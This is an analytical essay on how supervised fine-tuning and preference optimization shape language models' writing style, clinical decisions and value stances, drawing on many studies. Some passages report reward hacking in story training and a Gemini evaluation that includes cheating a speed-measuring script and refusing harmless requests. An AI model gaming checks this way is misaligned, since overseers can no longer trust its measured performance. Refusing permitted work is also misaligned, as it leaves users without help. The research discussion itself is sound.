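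The 28 writers then served as expert readers. Three of them and about 20 of the 516 college-educated general readers judged each pair of human and AI excerpts, and no writer judged their own work. Readers chose the better-written excerpt. In a separate task, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to the author's style. An odds ratio here is the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt divided by the odds that they chose the human one, so 1 means no preference and a higher number means readers preferred the AI excerpt.

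| Readers and question | Prompting alone: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | After fine-tuning: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, stylistic fidelity | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Expert readers, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, stylistic fidelity | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

With prompting alone, expert readers clearly preferred the human writing. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI writing, narrowly for quality and by a wide margin for style. Of the three models, the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o. With prompting alone, expert readers chose GPT-4o's excerpts for quality 19 percent of the time, the same as Gemini's, and Claude's 43 percent of the time. After fine-tuning, they chose GPT-4o's 58 percent of the time.

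Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analyzed the same contest by majority vote, with a smaller group of 131 general readers. When the AI was only prompted, most experts on a panel preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7 percent of pairs. After fine-tuning, most preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2 percent of pairs.

The comparison was not quite even. The human writers worked from 20 samples, while fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as much text as the prompts contained. GPT-4o also corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned excerpts, and the researchers regenerated any that left out required content. The experts' preference for the AI's quality is the least certain result. The estimate ranges from 52 to 64 percent within its margin of error, which doesn't account for there being only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one per author. Readers compared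 the AI's writing only with that of trained imitators, not with the original authors' work.

The improvement still shows that a large body of demonstrations can change a model's writing in ways that a few demonstrations and a description in the prompt do not. Beyond a certain point, more text made no detectable difference. The amount of training text did not predict how often readers preferred the AI across the 30 authors, who included Tony Tulathimutte, with only two published books, and Haruki Murakami, with 22.

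### Clichés and their cause

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to fine-tuning having removed habits that mark a text as AI-written, such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. When the models were only prompted, expert readers were much less likely to choose excerpts with high Pangram scores.

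The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables is explained by a third. They had Claude Opus 4.1 list the clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers checked the lists. When models were prompted, the share of words in clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

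This supports the explanation only in part. For the prompted models, Pangram gave high scores to nearly all the AI excerpts and none of the human ones, so its score is mostly a label for who wrote the text. Clichés therefore explain about a sixth of the experts' preference for human writing, and all three measured features of style together explain about a quarter. The drop to 1.3 percent is also less informative than it looks, because Pangram flagged only about one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts, which left hardly any link to explain. Using fewer clichés can bring a model level with human writers, but it doesn't explain why experts preferred the fine-tuned model.

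Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's "safe and somewhat polite" prose to "post-training guardrails", but they did not test a version of the model from before that training. The study therefore does not establish that preference optimization caused the clichés. If preference optimization did cause them, then comparisons made the writing worse and demonstrations repaired it.

Other researchers have not settled the matter either. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which examines why models so often correct themselves for emphasis, considers human feedback probably the decisive cause but calls this an inference. It cites Juzek and Ward's work on overused words such as "delve", which fits that explanation but does not establish the cause. Training after pretraining can also remove a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten essays before and after such training. The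 earlier version used four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and the later one used none in about 9,000.

There is more direct evidence that optimizing for preferences can create bad habits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that appeared as a model learned to write stories that a reward model scored highly. Early in training, characters exchanged lines that sounded profound but contradicted each other. Later, stories ran past 2,500 words with one epilogue after another. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), similarly optimized stories became more alike in style, but the preferences in that experiment came from another model, not from writers.

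The effect of comparisons also depends on whose preferences a developer collects. The general readers in the imitation contest chose the prompted models' writing, which contained clichés, for quality 57 percent of the time. Comparisons by similar readers might well reinforce the use of clichés, which comparisons by the expert readers would discourage.

### What the experts' choices contained

The expert readers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement on quality was 0.41 for the prompted pairs and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers. As in essay marking, pairwise comparisons captured a standard that the judges shared. The comparisons distinguished the prompted models' writing from good writing and reflected the improvement after fine-tuning.

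The experts could also recognize work better than their own. They often preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpt to one by a fellow MFA writer. If these 28 writers had supplied the demonstrations, the model would have learned from weaker examples, but their comparisons would have been just as discerning. The demonstrations worked as well as they did partly because prize-winning authors had written them.

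The researchers did not train any model on the experts' choices, so the study does not show that comparisons would have failed. Comparisons might have missed qualities that were absent from the samples. A fine-tuned model imitated Junot Díaz with Spanish slang and crude jokes that expert readers praised, whereas Gemini's prompted attempt was solemn and full of overwrought metaphors. Experts choosing between two such solemn attempts could not have steered the model toward the jokes, but several rounds of choices between fresh samples might have.

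Existing preference data are a poor guide to what reward models could learn from expert comparisons. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested standard reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, matched for length and free of factual and grammatical errors. The models picked the text people preferred only 52.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. *LitBench* (2025) trained reward models on Reddit users' story preferences, and they still ranked 40 percent of new pairs differently from people. The reward models in both studies learned mostly from non-experts.

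### Training on professional writers' edits

The closest work to the missing experiment uses edits. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), professional writers revised 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, making about eight changes to each. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) turned these revisions into pairwise comparisons by assuming that each edited version was better than its draft. It also used each version's score from 1 to 10.

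Like most of DITTO's pairs, these comparisons include the expert's own words. But here the two versions differ only where the writer changed something, so far fewer accidental differences can mislead the learner.

The resulting reward model picked the better text 74 percent of the time on a benchmark of 4,729 judgments, mostly by experts. GPT-4o scored 41 percent, worse than guessing, because it tended to pick AI writing over human writing. The new reward model scored only 51 percent on the part of the benchmark that recorded the choices of ordinary chatbot users. Either those choices were inconsistent or the users wanted something different from what professional writers want.

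The researchers then used the same edits as demonstrations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find weak phrases in a draft and rewrite them, had each model produce 20 revisions of a draft, and let the reward model choose the best. Nine professional writers ranked the results for 100 drafts, with 1 as the best possible rank:

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| First draft | 2.26 |
| A random revision | 2.09 |
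| The revision the reward model scored highest | 1.58 |

Most of the gain came from the reward model's choice of revision, which required no further work from the writers who had made the edits. The reward model also improved the random revisions, since the researchers had discarded any revision that scored below the draft. So a reward model trained on expert preferences did improve writing by professional writers' standards. But the researchers used it only to select revisions, not to train the model that wrote them, and they consider the result "no where near expert quality".

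They also found the edits too limited for scoring writing by award-winning authors. A reward model that had seen only AI paragraphs and their corrections had not fully learned to reward better human writing, so they retrained it with 180 published paragraphs, which were in effect demonstrations.

### Whether style is judgment

An author's style might consist of many small decisions about what suits a passage, or mainly of habits that make the author recognizable. Chakrabarty and Dhillon take the first view, arguing that the effects of Marilynne Robinson's prose "emerge from compositional judgment exercised sentence by sentence" and that no prompt could specify them.

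Some of the expert readers' explanations fit this view, especially when they praise what a writer left out. In a scene based on a Díaz story, a couple whose relationship is failing meet two people giddily in love. The human imitator had the narrator wonder "why you are here, why she is here". The fine-tuned model left these questions out, and a reader approved because the questions, as in the original, "are felt without needing to be said". Judging what readers don't need explained is like a doctor deciding to leave an unnecessary warning out of a handover note. Writing programs have taught "show, don't tell" since the 1940s, so the rule is not tacit, but applying it well still takes judgment.

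Other results suggest that a model can reproduce an author's manner without writing any better. Readers of the Kazuo Ishiguro imitations preferred the AI's version for style 94 percent of the time, but for quality only 49 percent. Expert readers as a whole also favored the fine-tuned models much more strongly for style than for quality. An individual voice is also not a professional norm, because novelists do not expect each other to write like Ishiguro.

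The experiment's summaries also specified the characters, the events and often the feelings, so the model only had to decide how to express them. A doctor writing a handover note uses much of their judgment to decide what to mention. Fine-tuning on thousands of summaries like the experiment's would not teach a model to make that decision, because each summary already specifies what to include.

Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers a few weeks after the contest. Each had received examples in which a judge had preferred an AI excerpt to theirs, and others in which they themselves had preferred an AI excerpt to a colleague's. They had seen only cases the AI won, which may have made their reactions stronger. One had "never thought a machine would be capable of style". Another now thought of the model as "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony".

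Several writers looked for something that imitation could not supply. One asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" Another distinguished writing for money from writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", and said AI removes what the process gives the writer. A third thought creative writing needs an insight that produces something completely new. On this view, the most important judgment is deciding what is worth writing, which the contest did not test.

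One writer later recalled comparing the excerpts mainly for readability and worried about having "gone for the easier as opposed to the more unique". An expert's quick choice between two excerpts may therefore rest on a standard that the expert would reject after more thought.

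## Clinical decisions: two medical comparisons with opposite results

Researchers can often check a model's medical decision against a doctor's, which they cannot do with literary style. Two studies used such checks to compare SFT with other kinds of training. One appears to favor DPO and the other SFT, but neither used training data in which clinicians chose between pairs of responses.

### What DPO added to SFT

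In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on five tasks. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers (SFT), kept the version that did best on a separate set of examples, and continued training it with DPO. The results therefore show what DPO adds after SFT, not how well DPO works without it.

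| Task | Training examples | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a urinary tract infection | 300 | A physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis |
| Deciding whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message | 1,300 | One physician's decision | The other option |
| Deciding whether the message is urgent | 1,300 | The same physician's decision | The other option |
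| Answering exam questions on diagnosis and treatment | 4,095 | The exam's answer key | A random wrong option from the exam |
| Summarizing a hospital discharge note | 4,500 | A summary by GPT-4 | A summary by Llama 2, a weaker model |

The next table gives the results. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positive cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

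| Task | Llama 3: original | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Mistral: original | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Who should answer (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Urgency (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Exam questions (accuracy) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summaries (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |

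Mistral's score is 0.52 in the paper's abstract but 0.58 in its main text. Either way, SFT did not significantly improve Mistral's decisions about who should answer.

SFT was enough for recognizing urinary infections, which followed a fixed rule requiring both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. DPO helped with the other tasks, except that Mistral got no better at judging urgency. Savage and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that SFT teaches a model to associate words with answers, while DPO teaches it subtler patterns because it also uses wrong answers.

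For the two decisions about patients' messages, the wrong answers contained no new information. If the doctor assigns a message to a physician, "medical assistant" is automatically wrong. Suppose the model always answers with one of the two labels. Let $z$ be the log-odds it gives the doctor's label, and $z_0$ their value after SFT. The two losses for that message are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta(z - z_0)\bigr)$$

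Both losses fall as the doctor's label becomes more probable, but at different rates. Once the model gives the right label a probability of 98 percent, raising $z$ by a small amount reduces the SFT loss by only 0.02 times that amount. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss initially falls by 0.05 times the increase for every message, whatever probability the model already gives the right label. The doctor had conveyed nothing more, so Llama's improvement from 0.58 to 0.74 must come from the way it was trained.

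DPO did receive extra information in the other two tasks where it helped. The researchers had made the exam questions open-ended, so the SFT model had never seen the wrong options, which were plausible mistakes. For the summaries, the pairs showed how GPT-4 differs from Llama 2. But GPT-4 also scored the results, so the higher scores may partly reflect that the models had learned to write more like GPT-4.

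Sorting patients' messages comes closest to requiring tacit judgment. But the physician who labeled them, one of the paper's authors, followed written criteria, and the researchers left out ambiguous messages, which probably included the cases where experience matters most.

### Infertility treatment

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) studied decisions on which good doctors can disagree, using 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. A model received details such as age, hormone levels, scan reports and medical history. It had to identify the type of infertility, give a diagnosis, and choose among 11 treatments and 12 drug schedules for stimulating the ovaries. It also had to set the starting dose and explain its reasoning.

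The doctors made the decisions in the training examples, but GPT-4o wrote the explanations, guided by six examples that two specialists prepared. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model, on these training examples. They then trained the fine-tuned model further in two ways, using 1,678 examples that included rare treatments and cases it had got wrong.

DPO always used the answer from the record as the preferred response and the SFT model's own answer as the rejected one. The other method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here it sampled five answers per patient, and a program scored them against the record. An answer earned 0.2 points for the right type of infertility, 0.3 for the treatment, 0.3 for the drug schedule,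 and 0.2 for a dose within 25 units of the doctor's, or 0.1 for a dose within 50. An answer with the right type and treatment, the wrong schedule, and a dose 40 units off would earn 0.6.

GRPO learned from the same kind of doctors' decisions as SFT, not from people's comparisons of responses. The researchers first turned those decisions into a score, which ignored the explanation and the written diagnosis.

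| Agreement with the doctor's record | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.6% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment | 73.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Drug schedule | 63.7% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| At least one correct diagnosis | 87.5% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Average error in the starting dose | 43.9 units | 45.1 units | 44.9 units |

GRPO did slightly better overall, averaging 77.1 percent over the first three rows to SFT's 76.7 percent. Its gain on treatment was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Liu and colleagues also added written guidelines, based on physicians' decision flowcharts, to the SFT model's prompt and told the model to use them only when unsure. This lowered its average to 75.0 percent.

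DPO did about as well as SFT on the fixed choices, but its written diagnoses were much worse. After a second pass through the training data, the fixed choices also got worse, with accuracy on treatment falling from 75 to 12 percent.

Two reproductive specialists who co-wrote the paper then reviewed 100 cases without knowing the source of each answer. For each case they chose the best of three answers: the SFT model's, the GRPO model's, and the original doctor's decisions with an explanation drafted by GPT-4o and edited by specialists. They did not review the DPO model. They chose SFT 51.2 percent of the time, GRPO 26.2 percent and the original decisions 22.6 percent. Much of SFT's lead over GRPO came from one reviewer, who favored it 77.5 percent of the time, while the other split 54 to 46.

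Readers have to infer what the reviewers valued from their ratings of the two models on a scale from 1 to 5. SFT averaged 4.17 for reasoning and 4.21 for the feasibility of the treatment plan, compared with 4.08 and 4.09 for GRPO. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) called both differences significant in a preprint with the same title, but in the journal version both fall just short of significance. The reviewers saw no clear difference in diagnostic accuracy. They found unsupported statements slightly more often in SFT's answers (18.5 percent of the time) than in GRPO's (15 percent).

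The feasibility ratings hardly depended on whether the model made the same decision as the original doctor. SFT's plans averaged 4.23 when the dose matched the record exactly and 4.19 when it did not. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reviewers were judging whether the plan made sense as a whole.

SFT may have had an advantage here because it trained on every word of the explanations, while GRPO's reward didn't depend on them. But GPT-4o wrote those explanations, so the result is better evidence that demonstrations can teach a model to explain decisions well than that they convey doctors' tacit judgment.

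### How both results can hold

Savage and colleagues compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO, whereas the infertility specialists compared SFT with SFT followed by GRPO. The only comparison the studies share is between a model before and after DPO, and those results conflict less than they seem to. DPO mostly helped with the short answers in the first study, made little difference to the fixed choices in the second, and seriously harmed only the written diagnoses.

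Longer answers give DPO more ways to reduce its loss without improving the decision. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that interpret medical images. A single word, such as "left" or "right", can determine whether an X-ray report is correct. When the researchers used reference answers as the preferred responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones, DPO taught the model to match the references' length without making it more accurate. The model still got better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, because the two differed in style.

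To fix this, they kept the model's own wording and corrected only the medical errors, so the two responses in a pair differed only in those corrections. They rewarded only the words that differed, and also trained the model not to give the answer when the relevant part of the image was obscured. The full method averaged 69.7 on a set of benchmarks with one model and 67.4 with another, compared with 64.5 and 62.7 for DPO.

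A difference in style may also have contributed to DPO's failure in the infertility study. In at least 300 of its training examples, the SFT model had chosen the right treatment and drug schedule, so the two answers differed mainly in other ways. But the SFT model had already learned to write like the preferred answers, which should have reduced the difference in style. In their preprint, Liu and colleagues suggested another cause, that long passages common to both answers had diluted the training signal.

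The studies also used different measures of success. Savage and colleagues mostly checked answers against a key, and GRPO also did slightly better than SFT on that kind of test. The infertility specialists read the explanations and judged the plan as a whole. Further training can improve the decisions that can be checked against a key while making the explanations worse.

Neither study tested what can be learned from clinicians' own choices. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected such choices for 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions. Three physicians judged each pair, and all three agreed on 55.2 percent of them. Ordinary users had judged the same pairs earlier, and the physicians' choices matched theirs only 60 to 64 percent of the time, so physicians seem to apply a somewhat different standard.

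GPT-5.1 then drafted criteria to explain each majority choice, and physicians corrected them. The physicians' work took 632 hours, or about five minutes per pair. Training on the criteria raised a small model's score from 5.2 to 22.9 percent on the hardest part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. In a pilot experiment, SFT on 9,000 demonstrations had not lastingly improved the same model's performance on new questions.

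This was not a fair test of demonstrations against comparisons either. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, using physicians' ideal answers and the benchmark's grading criteria, and the two training sets covered different questions. The successful method also trained on written criteria, not directly on the physicians' choices. But it shows a practical way to turn experts' choices into written rules. A model proposes reasons for a choice, and the experts only have to recognize which ones are right.

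### When models write better answers than doctors

The doctors' ideal answers in that pilot came from HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and detailed grading criteria that OpenAI developed with 262 doctors. GPT-4.1 grades answers against these criteria. OpenAI also used the benchmark to test whether doctors could write better answers than its models, with and without a model's draft to work from.

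The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors scored lowest when working alone but could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the doctors without editing. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors do not usually write chat-style replies, so the test may have favored the models.

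Evidence from 2026 on OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, medical documents and research questions, supports the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 when run in ChatGPT for Clinicians. About a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, so easy questions don't explain the models' higher scores.

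Physicians reached a similar verdict when they judged the answers themselves, which is a useful check because grading criteria might reward answers for mentioning everything. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a panel of physicians who reviewed 3,500 responses from models and from other physicians. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses higher than the physicians' responses on every criterion, and found the model less likely to miss warning signs or fail to ask for information it needed. A handover note requires the same kind of judgment about what could go wrong, although OpenAI tested it in health conversations, not on hospital wards.

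Experts' demonstrations can still be worse than a model's own answers when the experts have the model's help. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which 50 physicians worked on six diagnostic cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

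A model trained on demonstrations can still do better than the people who wrote them. If three doctors each make the right choice 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. A model that learns the most common decision from thousands of records can benefit in the same way. This may be one reason the infertility specialists preferred the SFT model to the original doctors. Another is that the original decisions may have depended on things missing from the data, such as a patient's preferences or finances. Learning the most common decision does not correct mistakes that most doctors make, so common omissions like those in the Geneva handovers would remain.

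When experts write worse answers than the model, SFT on their answers will tend to make the model worse, but their comparisons can still improve it. Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a question follows a normal distribution, and a doctor picks the better of two with probability $q$, however close they are. The chosen answer is then better than the model's average by

$$\frac{2q-1}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

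standard deviations. If each pair in the data collected by Lyu and colleagues had one better answer, and every physician had the same independent chance of choosing it, unanimous agreement on 55.2 percent of pairs would imply that $q$ was about 0.82. The chosen answers would be about 0.36 standard deviations better than average, even if no physician could have written them.

Doctors' demonstrations may still contain points that every available answer lacks, even if the demonstrations are worse on average. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) wrote 184 grading criteria from clinicians' ideal answers to five deliberately difficult cases. The best of three models, Claude Opus 4.7, met 47 percent of the criteria on average. All three missed the same 55 of the 108 most important criteria, so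 a clinician could not have taught those points by choosing among their answers. Since the criteria came from the clinicians' answers, the test does not show whether other doctors would have included the same points or considered them essential.

Doctors could supply missing points by editing the model's answer instead of writing their own. When a doctor adds a missing warning to an otherwise good answer, the model can learn something new without also learning the doctor's weaker writing. The original and edited versions also form a useful pair for preference optimization, as the professional writers' edits did.

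Experts' overall preferences may not fully reflect what they know about safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 blind comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers on separate criteria. The model the clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, also failed most often on harmlessness, in 18.0 percent of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B came second to last in preference but failed in only 6.8 percent. However, the second and third most preferred models also had low failure rates, and the models did not all answer the same questions.

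Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' individual choices than their ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. This is partly reasonable, because a clear and complete answer is more useful to a patient. But a developer who trained a model only on these choices would lose some of the safety judgments in the clinicians' separate ratings.

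## Values in general-purpose models: what SFT sets and preference optimization leaves alone

General-purpose models also have to answer questions that people disagree on because of their values, such as whether a country should accept fewer immigrants. A model can pick up a position on these questions even if its developers don't train it to take one. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced when this happens and concluded that models get their positions mainly from SFT, and that preference optimization on the usual data rarely changes them.

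A position on immigration is easy to put into words, so it is not tacit judgment. But a model that picks one up from data collected for another purpose has learned something nobody set out to teach, and it would have to learn an unwritten professional norm the same way.

### When models acquire their positions

The researchers selected 550 questions about values, 50 on each of 11 topics, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. At intervals during training, the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over the topic's 250 answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92 percent of them.

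They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two public data sets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points. The share came within the margin of error of its peak after 9 percent of the training, or about 69,000 examples. That is far more than a group of experts could write, but the researchers saved the model only once every 64,000 examples and so could have missed an earlier shift. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's neutral share by only 1 point and its support for immigration by 15.

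These differences match the training data. Of the WildChat examples related to the 11 topics, 72 percent were neutral, while 67 percent of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. The researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples more closely and found that 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions. The model therefore learned its neutrality largely from GPT-3.5's refusals.

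Since models wrote the responses in both data sets, this experiment shows that SFT can pass on conduct, but not that it can pass on an expert's judgment. A doctor may decline to give a patient an opinion on abortion because of a professional norm, and would know when the norm doesn't apply. Copying refusals gives a model little evidence of those exceptions.

### What standard preference data changed

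Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on about 61,000 pairs from one of two widely used preference data sets, UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), DPO and SimPO. PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is a form of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per word piece of the two responses and aims for a fixed margin between them.

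The researchers describe the resulting changes as "minimal to no value drift", but their UltraFeedback results include some large shifts. On climate change, SimPO raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points and PPO raised it by 20. For comparison, SFT produced a 38-point shift on immigration with WildChat and a 15-point shift with Alpaca. Most of the other changes on UltraFeedback were smaller. On abortion, for example, no stance moved by more than 13 points.

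The neutral share also fell by 5 to 24 points in all nine cases the paper reports (three topics for each of the three methods). If many neutral answers were refusals, preference optimization may simply have taught the models to refuse less, which would change how often they state a position but not necessarily the position itself.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller shifts to a low "value gap": the preferred and rejected responses in a pair usually take much the same stance. They measured the gap as the distance between the two responses' probabilities for support, neutrality and opposition. Two responses with probabilities of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.7, 0.3, 0) are 0.14 apart, while one that fully supports a topic and one that fully opposes it are 1.41 apart. In both data sets, most pairs had a small gap, and the responses differed mainly in length, tone and writing style.

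The coverage problem also applies to values. An annotator with firm views on immigration cannot express them by choosing between two answers that both support it.

### Pairs that take opposite sides

To find out whether the data or the methods were responsible, the researchers made pairs of responses with a large value gap. They had Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model, write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics, one supporting the value in question and one opposing it. In one version of the experiment the supportive response always counted as better, and in the other the opposing one did.

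The table shows the paper's results averaged over the 11 topics. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of answers that took the favored stance.

| SFT data | Stance the pairs favored | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

The WildChat rows are for the smallest Llama model. DPO changed its stances a great deal when the responses in each pair took different positions. On abortion, it raised support by 84 points or opposition by 90, depending on which response was marked as better. Comparisons could therefore overturn the positions the model held after SFT.

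Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves what SFT taught. This is true of the WildChat models, but after SFT on Alpaca, PPO moved answers toward opposition even more than DPO did. This may be because PPO can only reward answers the model already produces. The Alpaca model seems to have given more opposing answers to begin with, since training it toward support with DPO removed an average of 14 points of opposition, compared with about 1 point for the WildChat model. The Alpaca figures may be unreliable, because the paper prints identical shifts for a Llama model and a Qwen model, probably through a copying error.

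Different learning rates also weaken the comparison between methods. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO, so some of DPO's greater effect could come from its larger steps. The researchers followed settings that earlier work had recommended for each method.

Their account of DPO's $\beta$ also needs care. They write that a smaller $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model, and report tests on three topics that support this. The usual reading is the opposite, and it is how they describe the corresponding setting in PPO. Under the DPO loss, for the implied probability of the preferred response to reach 75 percent, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has to grow by a factor of

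$$\frac{g(y_w)}{g(y_l)} = 3^{1/\beta}$$

This is a factor of 9 if $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 59,000 if $\beta$ is 0.1, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model drift much further before reaching the same loss. A smaller $\beta$ also makes the loss less sensitive to each change in the model, which could slow learning in a short training run. The pattern Bhatia and colleagues saw may therefore hold in their experiments without being a general rule.

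### What annotators had a chance to choose

Researchers can find out what a set of comparisons could teach before anyone chooses between the responses. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this and applies it to seven preference data sets, including HH-RLHF. The paper distinguishes measurable preferences, the ways the two responses in a pair tend to differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict which response people chose.

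Their method trains a small neural network to describe the difference between two responses, usually with about four of 32 features. A language model then puts each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a statistical model estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

The preferences people can express depend strongly on how developers produce the responses being compared. Movva and colleagues examined two data sets whose annotators had received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In one, the responses came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. For the other, the developers asked a single model for four responses with diverse values. These differed more in values and substance, such as whether they discussed social justice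 or offered practical suggestions.

Before paying doctors to compare handover notes, a developer could run a similar check to see whether the notes differ on contingencies. But with only 32 features, the method might miss a norm that distinguishes just a few pairs in a hundred.

The 32 features accounted for about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. The rest could include qualities that are hard to put into words, but also ordinary differences that the list leaves out.

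Comparisons can also suggest norms that the annotators do not hold. In the data set collected by asking for diverse values, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political center or left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could learn to penalize it everywhere, even for users who want to know about it.

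In data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points. Many of those refusals were appropriate, and the preferred response was often unsafe. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these choices and trained a reward model on the corrected data. On a safety test where guessing would score 25 percent, its accuracy rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, with no clear loss elsewhere.

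### Gemini after SFT alone

The models in *Value Drifts* were small, and their developers had not designed the SFT data to teach values. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, reports evidence from a leading developer's own models. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, using Gemini's usual SFT data. They compared the results with the public versions, which had also been through the later stages of training.

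The tests covered several kinds of conduct:

- breaking rules under pressure to meet a target
- choosing wrongly in moral dilemmas designed for AI systems
- answering harmful requests, or refusing harmless ones that look harmful
- cheating on a programming task by exploiting how a script measures speed
- various unwanted behaviors in response to 50,000 real user prompts

The SFT-only models and the public ones behaved very similarly throughout, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, and planned to focus more of their safety work on SFT.

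They also warned against assuming that the finding applies to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. The finding also doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because the update does not report how the models behaved after pretraining alone. Pretraining can have a large effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding examples of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made models better aligned, and that the improvement persisted through later training.

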